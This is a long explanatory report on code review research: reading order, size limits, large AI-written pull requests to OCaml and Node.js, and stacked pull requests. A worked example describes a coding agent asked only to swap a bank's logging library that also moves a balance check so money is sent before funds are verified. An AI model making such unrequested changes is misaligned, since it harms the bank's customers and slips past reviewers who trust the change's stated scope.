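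Reviewers with higher memory scores found somewhat more delocalized defects (a correlation of 0.24), but no more of the other defects (−0.01). A good memory seemed helpful but not sufficient, since some high scorers found few delocalized defects.

The size of the change had a much clearer effect. Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. Because the defects might have differed in difficulty, Baum and colleagues also compared one type of defect, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change and 32 to 40% of the time in a large one. Unlike the Cisco and Mozilla studies, this experiment measured the share of defects that reviewers found.

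The experiment does not show whether size or lack of time was responsible, because participants chose how long to spend. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the small change, which displayed 31 lines, or about 16 seconds a line. On the large change with the swapped values, they spent 24 minutes on 490 lines, or about 3 seconds a line, so they may have skimmed it. Time spent was also the best predictor of how many defects a person found. If overloaded memory were the main problem, the performance of people with low memory scores should have dropped the most on the large changes, but the researchers found no reliable sign of that.

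The third question was whether a better order helps. Each participant saw the two large changes in different orders, one designed to be more helpful than the other. When the parts of each file stayed together, the median reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour in the better order and 5.5 in the worse one. Only 18 people made that comparison, so the difference could be chance. In a second comparison, where the orders could mix parts of different files, the median was higher for the better order, but the mean was slightly higher for the worse one. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, and they drew no firm conclusion about order.

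### Related code, risky code or tests first

The orders in that experiment came from the team's earlier study, in which 12 developers sorted printed pieces of a change and 201 reviewers answered a survey. The study's main principle is to keep related pieces together, which takes priority over the next principle, giving information before the reviewer needs it. In the survey, 102 of 123 respondents preferred related pieces side by side. In the column example, the routine would appear next to the call that misuses it, ideally on the same screen.

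Another approach is to put the riskiest file first, which requires some way to estimate risk. Bagirov and colleagues tried using the number of changed lines as the estimate. They took old reviews and calculated how high each order would have placed the files that reviewers had commented on. A review scored 1 if the top file had a comment, 1/2 if the first commented file was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. Alphabetical order averaged 0.538, and putting the largest edit first averaged 0.560, a very small improvement. The improvement was bigger for files in the Kotlin programming language, from 0.448 to 0.538.

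The test was biased towards alphabetical order, because reviewers wrote their comments while looking at an alphabetical list. On the other hand, a long edit gives reviewers more to comment on whether or not it is risky. The researchers also examined 235 reviews in which reviewers overlooked a file at first and commented on it only in a later round. A better order matters most for these files, but the scores were almost identical, at 0.364 and 0.370. Nobody in the study reviewed code in the new order, so it cannot show whether anyone would have found more defects that way.

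Starting with the tests has better experimental support. Tests describe what the code should do, but reviewers tend to neglect them. According to slides by Bacchelli (2022), reviewers are about half as likely to discuss test files as production code, the code that users run. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 93 developers. Those who read the tests first found the same share of the defects in the production code and a larger share of the defects in the tests.

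Reviewers already use several of these orders. In 44.6% of the 23,241 pull requests that Bouraffa and colleagues studied, reviewers did not comment in alphabetical order. About a fifth of those reviews went from the largest edit to the smallest. Where a change included both tests and production code, 29% started with the tests. Some of these matches must be coincidental when reviewers commented on only two or three files. The more files reviewers commented on, the closer their comments came to alphabetical order. This suggests that reviewers default to the tool's order in large changes, where a better order might help them most.

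AI systems could write a reading guide for each change, with a summary and a suggested order for reading the files. So far, the evidence on related tools mostly concerns developers' preferences. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two AI assistants at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that presented its own review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They saw promise in automatic summaries of complex changes but worried about false alarms and trust. Reviewers may prefer an assistant without missing fewer defects, and a guide that wrongly marks a file as routine could make them miss more.

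Authors can also suggest a review order themselves. In a comment on The Shape of Code's post, the programmer David Bakin says he often starts large pull requests with a list of the files in the order reviewers should read them.

### A 40-file change with one risky edit

Suppose a bank asks a coding agent to replace its logging library, which records what the software does. The agent edits 40 files, 12 of them tests. In 39 files it only swaps old logging instructions for new ones, at least three in each file. In `withdrawals.py` it swaps just one, but it also moves a line:

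```
-  check_balance(account, amount)
   send_payment(account, amount)
+  check_balance(account, amount)
```

A reviewer has an hour to read a diff of 40 files, shown in alphabetical order, and spends two minutes on each file, so the last ten go unread. The second-to-last file is `withdrawals.py`, where a change makes the bank send money before checking that the customer has it.

| Order | Position of `withdrawals.py` | Read within the hour? |
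|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 39 | No |
| Tests first, then alphabetical | 39 | No |
| Largest edit first | 40, because it has the fewest changed lines | No |
| Most past bug fixes first | 1, if it has needed the most fixes | Yes |

Ordering by risk works here only because the risk estimate is good. Size is a poor estimate of risk, since the dangerous edit is tiny. Sorting files by how closely they match the description of the change, another order that Bouraffa and colleagues looked for, would probably also fail, because the moved line has nothing to do with logging. A more useful tactic for this case is to begin with whatever doesn't fit in, as some of the developers interviewed by Baum and colleagues did.

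Ten files still go unread whichever order the tool uses. If the agent had also broken `audit_log.py`, which has never needed a fix, the alphabetical list would have shown it near the top, while the risk order might have put it among the last ten. Sorting strictly by risk can also separate a routine from the code that calls it, which can hide a delocalized defect. A tool could avoid this by grouping related files and then sorting the groups by risk.

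### Whether a better order can replace a size limit

Reordering files can raise the detection rate of one defect by more than it lowers that of another. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, detection of the discount defect rose by 25 percentage points when its file came first instead of last, while detection of the missing `break` fell by only 9 points when its file came last instead of first. Reviewers found an average of 1.04 defects with the discount defect first and 0.88 with the missing `break` first. This difference may be due to chance, but it illustrates how a team could find more defects by putting the code that needs the most thought first.

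The gain from reordering files is probably limited in large changes, because the reviewer still has the same number of files to read. *Does Order Matter?* found that each additional file lowers the odds that a given file receives a comment by 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. In the working-memory experiment, participants detected swapped values about half as often in the large change as in the small one, while the effect of order was too uncertain to confirm.

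Baum and Schneider, in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, argue for relying more on tools. They say that very small changes create overhead and duplicate work, so teams should leave changes at their "smallest natural size" and help reviewers understand the larger ones. This suits the logging replacement, which is one idea however many files it touches. But the moved balance check is a second idea, and reviewing it separately would be safest. A rule of one idea per change would lead to a separate review only if someone noticed that the agent had combined two ideas.

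Ordering is therefore most useful for changes that a team cannot sensibly split. It works best if the tool also shows which files the reviewer has opened, as *Does Order Matter?* recommends. Otherwise, an approval of the bank's 40 files looks the same whether the reviewer read all of them or stopped at 30.

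## Google's small-change rule and how such rules are enforced

Reviewers will leave some files unread if a change is large enough, whatever order they read in, so some organisations restrict the size of the changes authors may submit. Google publishes such a rule, which other companies have copied into their own handbooks. It sets no fixed maximum and lets the reviewer decide whether a change is too large.

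### What Google asks for

In *Small CLs*, Google asks authors to submit one self-contained change at a time. It considers 100 lines usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. The number of files also matters, so a 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread over 50. A reviewer may reject a change solely because of its size, though most will thank the author and ask for a series of smaller changes.

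Requiring changes to be "self-contained" also limits how small they can be. According to *Small PRs*, an adapted copy of the guidance, a change should include its tests, leave the system working and give the reviewer everything they need to understand it. An author who adds a routine for other code to use should include an example of that use. Otherwise the reviewer can't judge the routine, and the team may end up with code that nobody calls.

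Suppose the online shop wants to sell gift cards. The programmer could first tidy up the old voucher code without altering what it does, then add gift-card balances with their tests, and finally change the configuration to make gift cards visible to customers. Google recommends separating refactoring from new behaviour, although an author may include a small fix, such as renaming a variable, in the same change. Keeping the configuration change separate makes it easier to roll back.

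Google favors small changes because they are faster to review, easier to revert, and easier for a reviewer who lacks the author's context. The author has known the code since the first line, while the reviewer often starts with nothing, so a change that seems modest to the author can overwhelm the reviewer. Splitting a finished change is also a lot of work, so Google advises authors to plan small changes from the start.

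Some changes can't be small. A testing flyer from Google gives the example of changing the type of value that a widely used routine accepts, which may mean editing dozens of files at once. For features that are unsafe when half finished, it suggests using a flag, a switch that keeps the new code turned off. Google regards other exceptions as extremely rare. In those cases the author should get the reviewers' consent in advance, expect a long review and test with extra care.

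### Google's changes from 2014 to 2016

*Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million changes that Google merged into its main codebase between January 2014 and July 2016. The researchers excluded unreviewed changes and tried to filter out those made by automated processes. They also interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 people who had recently written changes.

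The median change at Google was 24 lines long, and more than a tenth of changes altered a single line. Over 35% touched only one file, and about 90% touched fewer than ten. More than three-quarters had only one reviewer. Authors waited less than an hour for a first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. The median review took less than four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of AMD, Chrome OS and Microsoft.

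Developers at Google spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code. All 44 survey respondents considered review at Google valuable, but the least satisfied had submitted tiny changes of a word or two lines, or changes needed only to trigger another process. Every change takes some of a reviewer's time, and very small changes leave the reviewer little to improve.

These figures predate AI systems that write whole changes. They also don't show that Google's rule keeps changes small. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* found a median change size of 22 lines in 100 popular GitHub projects, almost the same as Google's, though the two studies may count edited lines differently. Many of those projects also recommend small changes, but usually in vague terms. The researchers could not tell from their data whether developers were following this advice or whether most programming tasks, such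 as fixing a bug, need few lines.

Nor does size alone explain Google's speed. Sadowski and colleagues also credit the single reviewer and a culture that expects quick replies.

### Whether small changes merge faster

Many people recommend small changes because they expect them to be merged sooner. *The ideal PR is 50 lines long*, published by Graphite, which sells review tools, advises developers to aim for a median of 50 lines and warns that departing from it may slow them down.

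*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* tested this on 826,259 merged pull requests. The correlation between a request's size and the time from submission to merging was 0.26, ranging from 0.20 for TypeScript projects to 0.37 for Python projects. A smaller set of projects on two other review platforms showed no sign of a stronger link. Smaller requests tended to merge sooner, but size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how requests rank by speed, so an author who halves a change can't count on it merging noticeably earlier. The researchers concluded that size and merge time are unrelated, which slightly overstates the result.

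The result is consistent with Google's quick responses to small changes, because the time to merge includes every delay before the merge. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) found that small changes get a faster first response, but that approved changes often wait for someone to merge them. It suggests merging changes automatically once they are approved. An older study of the Linux kernel similarly found that a patch's size was linked to the time reviewers took, but not to the time until the patch entered the kernel.

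The GitHub study included only merged requests, so it leaves out large ones that reviewers refused or authors abandoned. It also timed each request separately, so it doesn't measure the delay that builds up when an author splits a feature and each part must wait for the one before. Authors can avoid some of that delay by submitting the parts as a stack, so that reviewers can start on later parts before the earlier ones merge.

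Speed is therefore a weak reason for a size limit. The case has to rest on better reviews and easier reverts.

### Refusals, warnings and blocks

Google enforces its small-change rule through custom, and reviewers may reject a change for being too large. The Linux kernel project works the same way, and it tells contributors to put each logical change in its own patch. The kernel's documentation also sets a 100-line maximum, but only for fixes to versions already released.

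Reviewers seem to reject few patches for their size. Only 0.3% of rejected patches at Mozilla and Eclipse, a project that makes programming tools, were turned down for being too large, according to a study cited in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*. Authors there may already have kept their patches small, but reviewers may also have approved large ones because they didn't want to send back a colleague's finished work. Enforcing a size limit by custom works well only where junior reviewers are comfortable saying no to senior authors.

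A tool can count the lines in a change and add a warning or a label such as "large" before anyone opens it. This helps reviewers set aside enough time, and the author can still go ahead. A warning would suit advice like Chromium's. Chromium asks contributors to stay under 500 lines, including tests, but stresses that this is not formal policy. It would accept 200 lines of production code with 600 lines of repetitive tests, but a simple line counter can't tell whether tests are repetitive. People will stop noticing the warning if half of all changes carry it.

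The strictest option is an automatic check that blocks the merge. Google's review tool has such checks for style and failing tests, among other things, and a developer who wants to merge anyway has to override them explicitly. A size check could work the same way. The overrides would leave a record of how often the limit blocks a change that a developer wants to merge. Without an override, the check could delay an urgent repair that is only ten lines over the limit.

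In *Small Batches Still Matter When Agents Write The Code*, Anastasov describes a team he spoke to in October 2026 that tries to cap pull requests at 500 lines but keeps failing. The team wanted to stop colleagues from sending each other 10,000 lines of careless AI-written code. Anastasov attributes the failure to agents, which never tire and keep going until the feature looks complete. He doesn't say how the team enforced its cap, so it's unclear whether a blocking check would have worked better.

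He recommends dividing the work before the code is written. The agent first writes a plan to a file. For each piece of the plan, a new agent session reads the plan, makes one change that people can review and deploy separately, and updates the plan. This applies Google's advice about planning small changes to an agent. It takes less effort than asking a reviewer to send back 10,000 finished lines, but somebody still has to check that the plan divides the work sensibly.

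### What the limit counts

A blocking check also needs a precise rule for which lines count. Suppose the gift-card change adds 150 lines of production code and 250 lines of tests, and deletes a 600-line file of old voucher code. A tool has also added 2,400 lines to a lock file, which lists the exact version of every outside library the shop uses.

| Way of counting | Lines | Within a limit of 500? |
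|---|---|---|
| Every line added or removed | 3,400 | No |
| Generated files left out | 1,000 | No |
| Generated files left out, a deleted file counted as one line | 401 | Yes |
| New production code only | 150 | Yes |

The third method probably best reflects the effort of reading this change. Google similarly encourages small changes but makes exceptions for large deletions and automated refactoring. Sadowski and colleagues found that the average number of comments per change rose with size, peaked at 12.5 at about 1,250 lines, and then fell because larger changes often consisted of generated code or deletions.

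Exemptions can matter more than the limit itself. The GitHub researchers sorted a random sample of 100 unusually large pull requests by purpose. Only 31 added new code and 7 fixed bugs, while 25 were major refactorings and 12 were backports, which copy existing work into an older version of a program. The rest updated libraries or documentation, merged branches or removed dead code. A limit that counted every line would have applied mostly to changes that neither added features nor fixed bugs.

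But the exempted lines aren't always safe. A lock file can bring in a library that nobody on the team has examined, and a deletion can remove a security check. A team could exempt such lines from the limit and still ask a reviewer to look at them.

Authors can also satisfy a line limit without making the reviewer's job easier. They can leave the tests for a later change, squeeze several instructions onto one line or mark a handwritten file as generated. The simplest trick is to split a 1,000-line change in half at an arbitrary point. The first reviewer approves routines that nothing uses yet, and the second sees them used but doesn't examine how they work. Google's requirements to include tests and show how a new routine will be used prohibit some of these tricks, but a person has to enforce those requirements.

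### OCaml and 13,000 lines

Two open-source projects recently received requests far beyond any of these limits. In late 2025 Joel Reymont submitted about 13,000 lines, mostly written by Anthropic's Claude, to the OCaml programming language project. The code added debugging information in the standard DWARF format, which lets a programmer pause a compiled program and see which line of the source code is running.

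The maintainers rejected the request. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists their reasons as copyright concerns, a lack of reviewers and a poor fit with how the project works. Reymont's forum thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, quotes a comment that the long-known difficulty was finding a version that maintainers agree "comes at a reasonable maintenance burden". On copyright, Reymont said he had asked an AI to compare the code with existing work and it had reported substantial differences, which was unlikely to reassure anyone who already doubted the AI's output.

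The lack of reviewers is plausible. At 400 lines an hour, reading 13,000 lines once takes more than 32 hours, which is about as much time as the average Google developer spent reviewing code in ten weeks in 2016. The code would also need maintenance long after the review, and Reymont had said that he used the compiler but did not develop compilers professionally.

In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a discussion of his 22,000-line pull request to a Julia project, Reymont argued that DWARF support can't be added piecemeal because it either works or it doesn't. Another participant said they would refuse a pull request of that size to their own project because they lacked the time and mental capacity to review it, wouldn't be able to maintain the project afterwards, and wouldn't lend their credibility to code they didn't know. They suggested extracting manageable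 pieces or starting a separate package. A separate package lets users try the code without making the existing maintainers responsible for it.

### Node.js and 19,000 lines

In January 2026 the Node.js project, which makes software for running JavaScript programs on servers and other computers, received an even larger request, this time from a member of its own steering committee. Matteo Collina proposed a virtual file system, which lets a program treat data in memory as if it were files on disk. *The DCO Debate* (2026), from Collina's newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, puts the request at almost 19,000 lines across about 80 files. He had built it over Christmas with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and said he had checked every line.

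By 23 March the total had grown to 21,717 lines. Collina broke this down into 52% tests, 43% code and 6% documentation in the request, *Virtual File System for Node.js* (mcollina, 2026). The feature had to intercept file operations at more than 164 places in existing code. Collina kept the request whole because he thought reviewers could judge the design only by seeing it in use, and that separating the two would require a lot of rework.

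Reviewers did engage with it. On the first day, one pointed out that the design seemed to overlook requirements users had supplied four years earlier, an objection that depended more on knowing the project than on reading the diff closely. Two months later, a commenter found a different kind of problem. An operating system gives each open file a number, and Collina's code numbered virtual files from 10,000 upwards. Linux readily gives such numbers to real files, so a real file and a virtual one could have ended up with the same number. Collina switched to a safer range suggested by another developer.

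Collina's description of the request included a guide to the main parts of the change. The commenter found the fault only because a note in that description led them to look at that code. We can't tell from this one case how many other faults reviewers missed.

The public dispute was mainly about AI. Fedor Indutny, a long-standing contributor, started a petition against AI-generated code in Node.js core. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) reports that the petition questioned whether reviewers could adequately verify a machine-written change of this scale. The petition itself, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, gives more space to copyright, ethics and the effect on new contributors. It also asks that reviewers be able to reproduce generated code without paying for an AI subscription. The foundation that supports Node.js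 took legal advice and said it had no objection to AI-assisted contributions under the project's licensing rules.

Node Weekly (2026) summarised programmers' comments on Reddit as largely in favour of AI assistance but against pull requests of more than 10,000 lines.

Collina eventually split the work. On 6 May he extracted a smaller request containing the new file system without its connections to existing code, and the project merged it (mcollina, 2026). The changelog *Major crypto, streams, and new VFS work* (2026) records its arrival on 23 May, behind a switch for experimental features. Six days later, *VFS lands, Buffer pooling grows* (2026) recorded the next part, which connected the file system to the ordinary file functions. The original request was still open in July. By 29 October, the feature no longer needed the switch in a test release of Node.js 27 (Mammino and Casciaro, *What's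 new in Node.js 27*, 2026).

This undermines the claim that the request could not be split, but Collina's reasoning was partly right. By May, reviewers had discussed the complete design for more than three months, so they could accept the first part knowing how the rest would use it. A team could do this deliberately by treating a huge AI-written change as a prototype, agreeing on the design and then merging the code in pieces. Each piece would still need a proper review, because reviewers may have agreed on the design without checking the code.

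Node.js has since adopted a policy on large pull requests. When RafaelGSS (2026) proposed separate AI guidelines, one reviewer suggested adding that AI-assisted pull requests must remain "human-reviewable" and that large ones must follow the size policy whether or not AI helped write them.

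## Stacked pull requests at Facebook and GitHub

Keeping changes small is hardest for an author when each change depends on the one before. For example, a programmer might submit the first part of a feature and wait a day for approval. The second part needs code from the first, which is not yet in the shared version. The programmer can switch to another task or keep adding to the open change. Adding to it is easier, so slow reviews give authors a reason to make large changes.

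Stacked pull requests let an author keep working while earlier parts of a change await review. The author builds the second part on top of the unapproved first part and submits it as a separate pull request, then does the same with the third. Each reviewer sees only what one part adds.

### From Diffcamp to GitHub

Evan Priestley joined Facebook, now Meta, in April 2007, when its engineers reviewed one another's code by email. In *Phabricator Project History*, he recalls spending a lot of time waiting for reviews. This was a major reason he and Luke Shepard built a review tool, Diffcamp, in one night at a company hackathon. Priestley renamed it Differential in 2010, and Facebook released it publicly in 2011 as part of a set of tools called Phabricator.

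Early stacks took a lot of manual work. In *Phabricator workflow vs. GitHub*, a Haskell mailing-list discussion, one developer describes typing "Depends on: D1234" into a change's description to link it to the change below. After revising a lower change, the author also had to rebase those above it, re-applying their edits on top of the new version. Ordered series of dependent patches are older than these tools. Linux kernel contributors have long sent them, as Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems*.

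For years GitHub had no built-in support for stacked pull requests, so other companies added it. Former Meta engineers founded Graphite, and Meta released its own tool, Sapling. In *Twenty years of stacking commits*, Danjou says he first relied on scripts, which tended to break on other people's machines, and later helped build a product called Mergify Stack. In *Making a Version of Stacked Diffs Work for a GitHub Org*, Koch describes a small team of engineers and AI agents that tried to stack changes without any new tool and got "about half" of the benefit.

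GitHub opened its own version of stacked pull requests to a waiting list on 13 April 2026, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Targets Large Merge Problem with Stacked PRs*. It opened the feature to everyone as a public preview on 30 July. The feature left preview on 6 October and is now part of every github.com plan, according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026).

GitHub's *About stacked pull requests*, written during the preview, requires all parts of a stack to be in the same repository, and the October announcement mentions no change to this. Outside contributors to open-source projects usually work in their own copy of the repository because they don't have permission to add branches to the original. A newcomer with 13,000 lines for OCaml would probably have been unable to submit them as a GitHub stack.

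### A product search in four parts

GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* uses the example of an online shop whose chat assistant gives made-up answers. The shop wants the assistant to search its real products. The feature came to 1,721 changed lines as a single pull request. GitHub divides it into a stack of four parts, with the foundation at the bottom.

| Part | What it adds | What its reviewer checks |
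|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | Product cards on the screen | Does every card link to a real product? |
| 3 | Logic that makes the assistant answer from search results | What happens if the search fails or finds nothing? |
| 2 | An interface through which other code can search | Does it reject invalid requests? |
| 1 (bottom) | The product catalogue and the code that reads it | Are the data types right, and does the code validate the data? |

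The reviewer of part 3 sees only the difference between part 2 and part 3, so the diff contains none of the catalogue code. A map on the page links to the other parts. GitHub recommends reading the descriptions from the top of the stack down to learn what the feature is for, then reviewing the code from the bottom up. Different people can review different parts at the same time.

Suppose the reviewer of part 1 asks the author to store prices in cents, because calculations with decimal fractions can introduce rounding errors:

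```
-  { name: "Kettle", price: 25.00 }
+  { name: "Kettle", price: 2500 }
```

The author makes the correction in part 1. The other three parts still build on the old version, so GitHub warns that the branches have diverged and blocks the merge. A button or a command then rebases the stack, re-applying part 2 on top of the corrected part 1, part 3 on top of the new part 2, and so on. If part 2 had edited the same lines as the correction, the author or an agent would have to decide how to combine the two edits. Automatic tests then run again on every part.

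Rebasing applies the correction to the later parts of the stack, but it does not update code that relied on the old behaviour. If part 4 prints a euro sign followed by `price`, the screen now shows the kettle's price as €2500. No lines conflict, so the rebase succeeds, and the diff of part 4 looks the same as before. Unless a test checks the displayed price, someone has to remember that part 4 uses `price`.

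Merging one part of a stack also merges every part below it. In a stack of four, merging part 2 brings in parts 1 and 2 and leaves parts 3 and 4 open. Many teams use a merge queue, which tests approved changes against the latest shared code before merging them. Since October, a stack has gone through GitHub's queue as one group.

Merging part of a stack is safe only if the program still works without the rest. Sellers (2026), in *Use Stacked Pull Requests to Make AI Code Review Managable*, gives the example of an early database change that breaks the version customers are using. A team can design each part to work alone, for instance by keeping the feature switched off, or wait to merge anything until reviewers have approved the whole stack.

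### Planning a stack or cutting up a finished change

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of the agent-written pull requests it examined combined several tasks, and that excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection. Reviewers at Mozilla and Eclipse had almost never cited size as a reason for rejecting patches.

GitHub supplies a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads before working with stacked pull requests. The instructions in a copy on SkillsMP, a directory of such files, require the agent to plan the parts in order of dependency before writing code. Those in Tessl's *gh stack* also forbid building everything in one place and splitting it afterwards.

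GitHub's *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* advises developers to have the agent build only the bottom part of the stack and to review it before requesting the next, since every later part inherits its mistakes. Like Anastasov, Sellers starts with a written plan, and he wants to approve each part's purpose, files, tests and dependencies before the agent writes any code. The agent must then stop at the end of each part, because continuing into the next would again produce one large change, even if it were labeled as several.

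*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that the programmers Armin Ronacher and Mitchell Hashimoto deliberately give agents tasks whose results will be small enough to review. According to InfoQ, the developer Joe Buza limits each part of a change to 200 lines and requires it to make sense on its own.

Sellers wants each part to include its own tests, as Google does for small changes. GitHub's tutorial instead has a sample plan for a login feature that puts the tests in the fourth and last part, so reviewers of the first three would have no tests to read.

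The alternative is to let the agent finish and then divide the result. Graphite says this helps when the author does not yet know what the final code will look like. Dividing the result can be hard, though, because some edits only work together. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program with a list of storage systems and a default choice. One edit replaces `local` with `sqlite` in the list, and another changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`. If either edit is applied without the other, the default isn't on the list and the program fails to start.

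To find out how common this is, Jiang and colleagues took 131 finished changes that a Claude Opus 4.6 agent had written for 100 Python projects. The median change touched seven files and added 350 lines. They split each change into a series of steps with four existing methods, the simplest of which made one step per file or per block of edited lines. Depending on the method, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting series contained at least one step after which the program's tests would not load.

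Jiang and colleagues' own method, RucTangle, loads the tests after every step. If that fails, it tries a different order, then asks an agent to regroup the edits, and finally joins neighbouring steps until the code runs. All 131 of its series passed, with a median of eight steps, and dividing a change took under five minutes on average. The experiment shows that an agent can split a finished change without breaking the program at any step. It does not show that the pieces are easier to read, because no one was asked to review them.

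In a test of whether the pieces help other agents repair faults, four of the six models did better with the divided history, one did the same and one did slightly worse. One model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and another's from 30.8% to 36.0%. The agents also received the result of an automatic search for the step that introduced the fault, which may account for much of the gain.

None of these sources directly compares planned stacks with divided ones. Planning lets a person object to the catalogue's design before the agent has built three parts on it. Dividing a finished change only rearranges decisions the agent has already made. But a plan can be wrong, and an agent that discovers the problem in part 3 has to go back and correct part 1.

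### What it costs to keep a stack up to date

The best data on the drawbacks of stacks come from Gerrit, where they are called relation chains. Belhouchette and colleagues examined 29,580 chains in 15 open-source projects belonging to OpenStack, Wikimedia and ONAP. Chains became more common in ten projects and less common in four. In 12 projects, the median chain had only two changes.

Changes in a chain stayed in review a median of 2.6 times longer than separate changes of similar size. Much of the difference could come from when authors submit each change, since review time is counted from submission. Suppose reviewers handle a four-part feature one part a day. If the author submits each part only after the previous one has merged, each part waits one day. If the author submits all four at once, they wait one, two, three and four days, or 2.5 on average. The feature takes four days either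 way.

Authors in the study often submitted parts together, with a median of 14 minutes between one part and the next. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because most chains were pairs, and the same calculation gives an average wait of 1.5 days for pairs.

The result also varies with the size of the change and the project. In the Wikimedia projects, chained changes of under ten lines left review sooner than separate ones, with a median of 12 minutes compared with 95. Above 1,000 lines, separate changes took 23 minutes and chained ones took 59 hours. Few people can read 1,000 lines in 23 minutes, so many of those separate changes were probably generated or routine. In ONAP, changes of 30 to 99 lines took about 25 hours whether or not they were chained.

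The study doesn't compare four chained changes with one change containing the same code, a comparison that would help a team decide whether to stack. Belhouchette and colleagues also warn that chained work may simply be more complex.

Rebasing is a more certain drawback. About a third of chained changes were rebased onto a different version of the code during review, not counting routine updates. Changes in the middle of a chain generally needed the most revisions and rebases, since they wait for the change below and delay the one above.

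Each rebase also adds test runs. If the reviewer of the product catalogue asks for three rounds of corrections, and the author rebases the stack after each, the tests run four times on each of the four parts, or 16 times in all, compared with four times for a single pull request. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* points users to ways of skipping redundant runs.

In OpenStack, chained changes had a median of 10 to 14 recorded test jobs, depending on their position in the chain, while separate changes had a median of zero. OpenStack tests changes before merging them, so the zero is hard to believe and the true difference is probably smaller.

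Some teams set GitHub to cancel an approval when the code changes afterwards. During the preview, a stack could lose its approvals merely because other people had merged work into the shared code. GitHub now keeps the approvals in that case, provided the stack itself has not changed. A correction to part 1 does change the stack. Asking the other three reviewers to approve again takes their time, but the wrongly priced kettle shows why they might need to look.

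Alan West, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, puts the practical limit at three or four parts, because keeping track of the dependencies takes too much effort beyond that. This is one person's estimate, and West was writing about rebasing every branch by hand, which GitHub has since largely automated. Danjou shows a stack of nine from his team's work moving a program to the Rust language. A long series of nearly independent steps is probably easier to manage than four parts that all use the same price field.

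InfoQ also reports a more basic objection from online discussions, that independent changes don't need a stack and that reviewing dependent ones separately makes no sense. The product search suggests that many questions about dependent changes can be answered separately. A reviewer can check whether the catalogue rejects bad data without knowing how the cards will look. The objection is stronger for questions about how the parts fit together, such as what unit a price is in.

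### GitHub's figures and its customers' praise

GitHub says that projects using stacks during the preview merged 9% more code than comparable projects. It also says that over two-thirds of the top 1% of projects now use stacks and have cut their time to merge by 5%. It doesn't explain how it chose the comparison group, what makes a project "top" or whether the projects were already speeding up. Teams that adopt a new review feature early may also be producing more code with agents. Neither figure measures defects, and Sellers points out that more merged code isn't necessarily better code.

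InfoQ cites an analysis of 1.5 million pull requests in which those of 200 to 400 lines had 40% fewer defects than larger ones, and reviewers approved them three times as fast. The analysis compared pull requests of different sizes, so it isn't evidence about the effects of stacking.

The rest of the evidence is testimony that GitHub chose to publish. In GitHub's July announcement, TED's technology chief, Andy Merryman, says that stacks make reviews faster and more accurate, but gives no numbers. Tim Neutkens, who leads the Next.js web framework at Vercel, had used them for several months and found changes easier to review. Charlie Marsh, the founder of the programming-tools company Astral, called the feature amazing after one merge.

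These accounts are good evidence that some experienced developers like working with stacks. No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers find more defects in a stack than in one large pull request. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes an experiment on separating unrelated edits, but the experiment did not involve stacks.

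## An experiment on splitting changes, and faults that arise between them

Size limits and stacks are both based on the assumption that people review separate parts better than one combined change. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues tested part of this assumption by giving one group of reviewers a combined change and another group the same edits split into parts. Splitting also carries a risk that their experiment did not measure, since two changes can each be correct and still break the program once both are merged.

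### The same edits as one pull request or two

The 28 participants were 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They first added three features to an arcade game of about 3,000 lines of Java, so that they would know the code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. Some changes gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour, and the rest were a refactoring that moved logic shared by all the enemies into one place. The researchers had planted three defects.

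Half the participants, chosen at random, received the new behaviour and the refactoring in a single pull request. The other half received them as two separate pull requests.

| Result for 14 reviewers | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

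Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. According to a questionnaire, the two groups understood the purpose of the edits equally well, but the group with two pull requests considered the work better structured.

In screen recordings, reviewers of the split version more often opened related files to see how the rest of the game used the code, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. One reviewer of the single pull request complained that only one class used a certain method, when several did. Looking at those other classes would have prevented the mistake.

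With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on the number of defects found. Reviewers of the split version found an average of 0.2 fewer defects each than the other group, which averaged 1.4. Given how much individuals varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more, so splitting might reduce the number found by about half or increase it by about a quarter. The result makes a dramatic improvement unlikely.

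The finding on false alarms is also fragile, because it rests on seven comments that one researcher classified. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 3%, but the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. A common correction for just the three kinds of comment would require a probability below 1.7% for the difference to count as significant.

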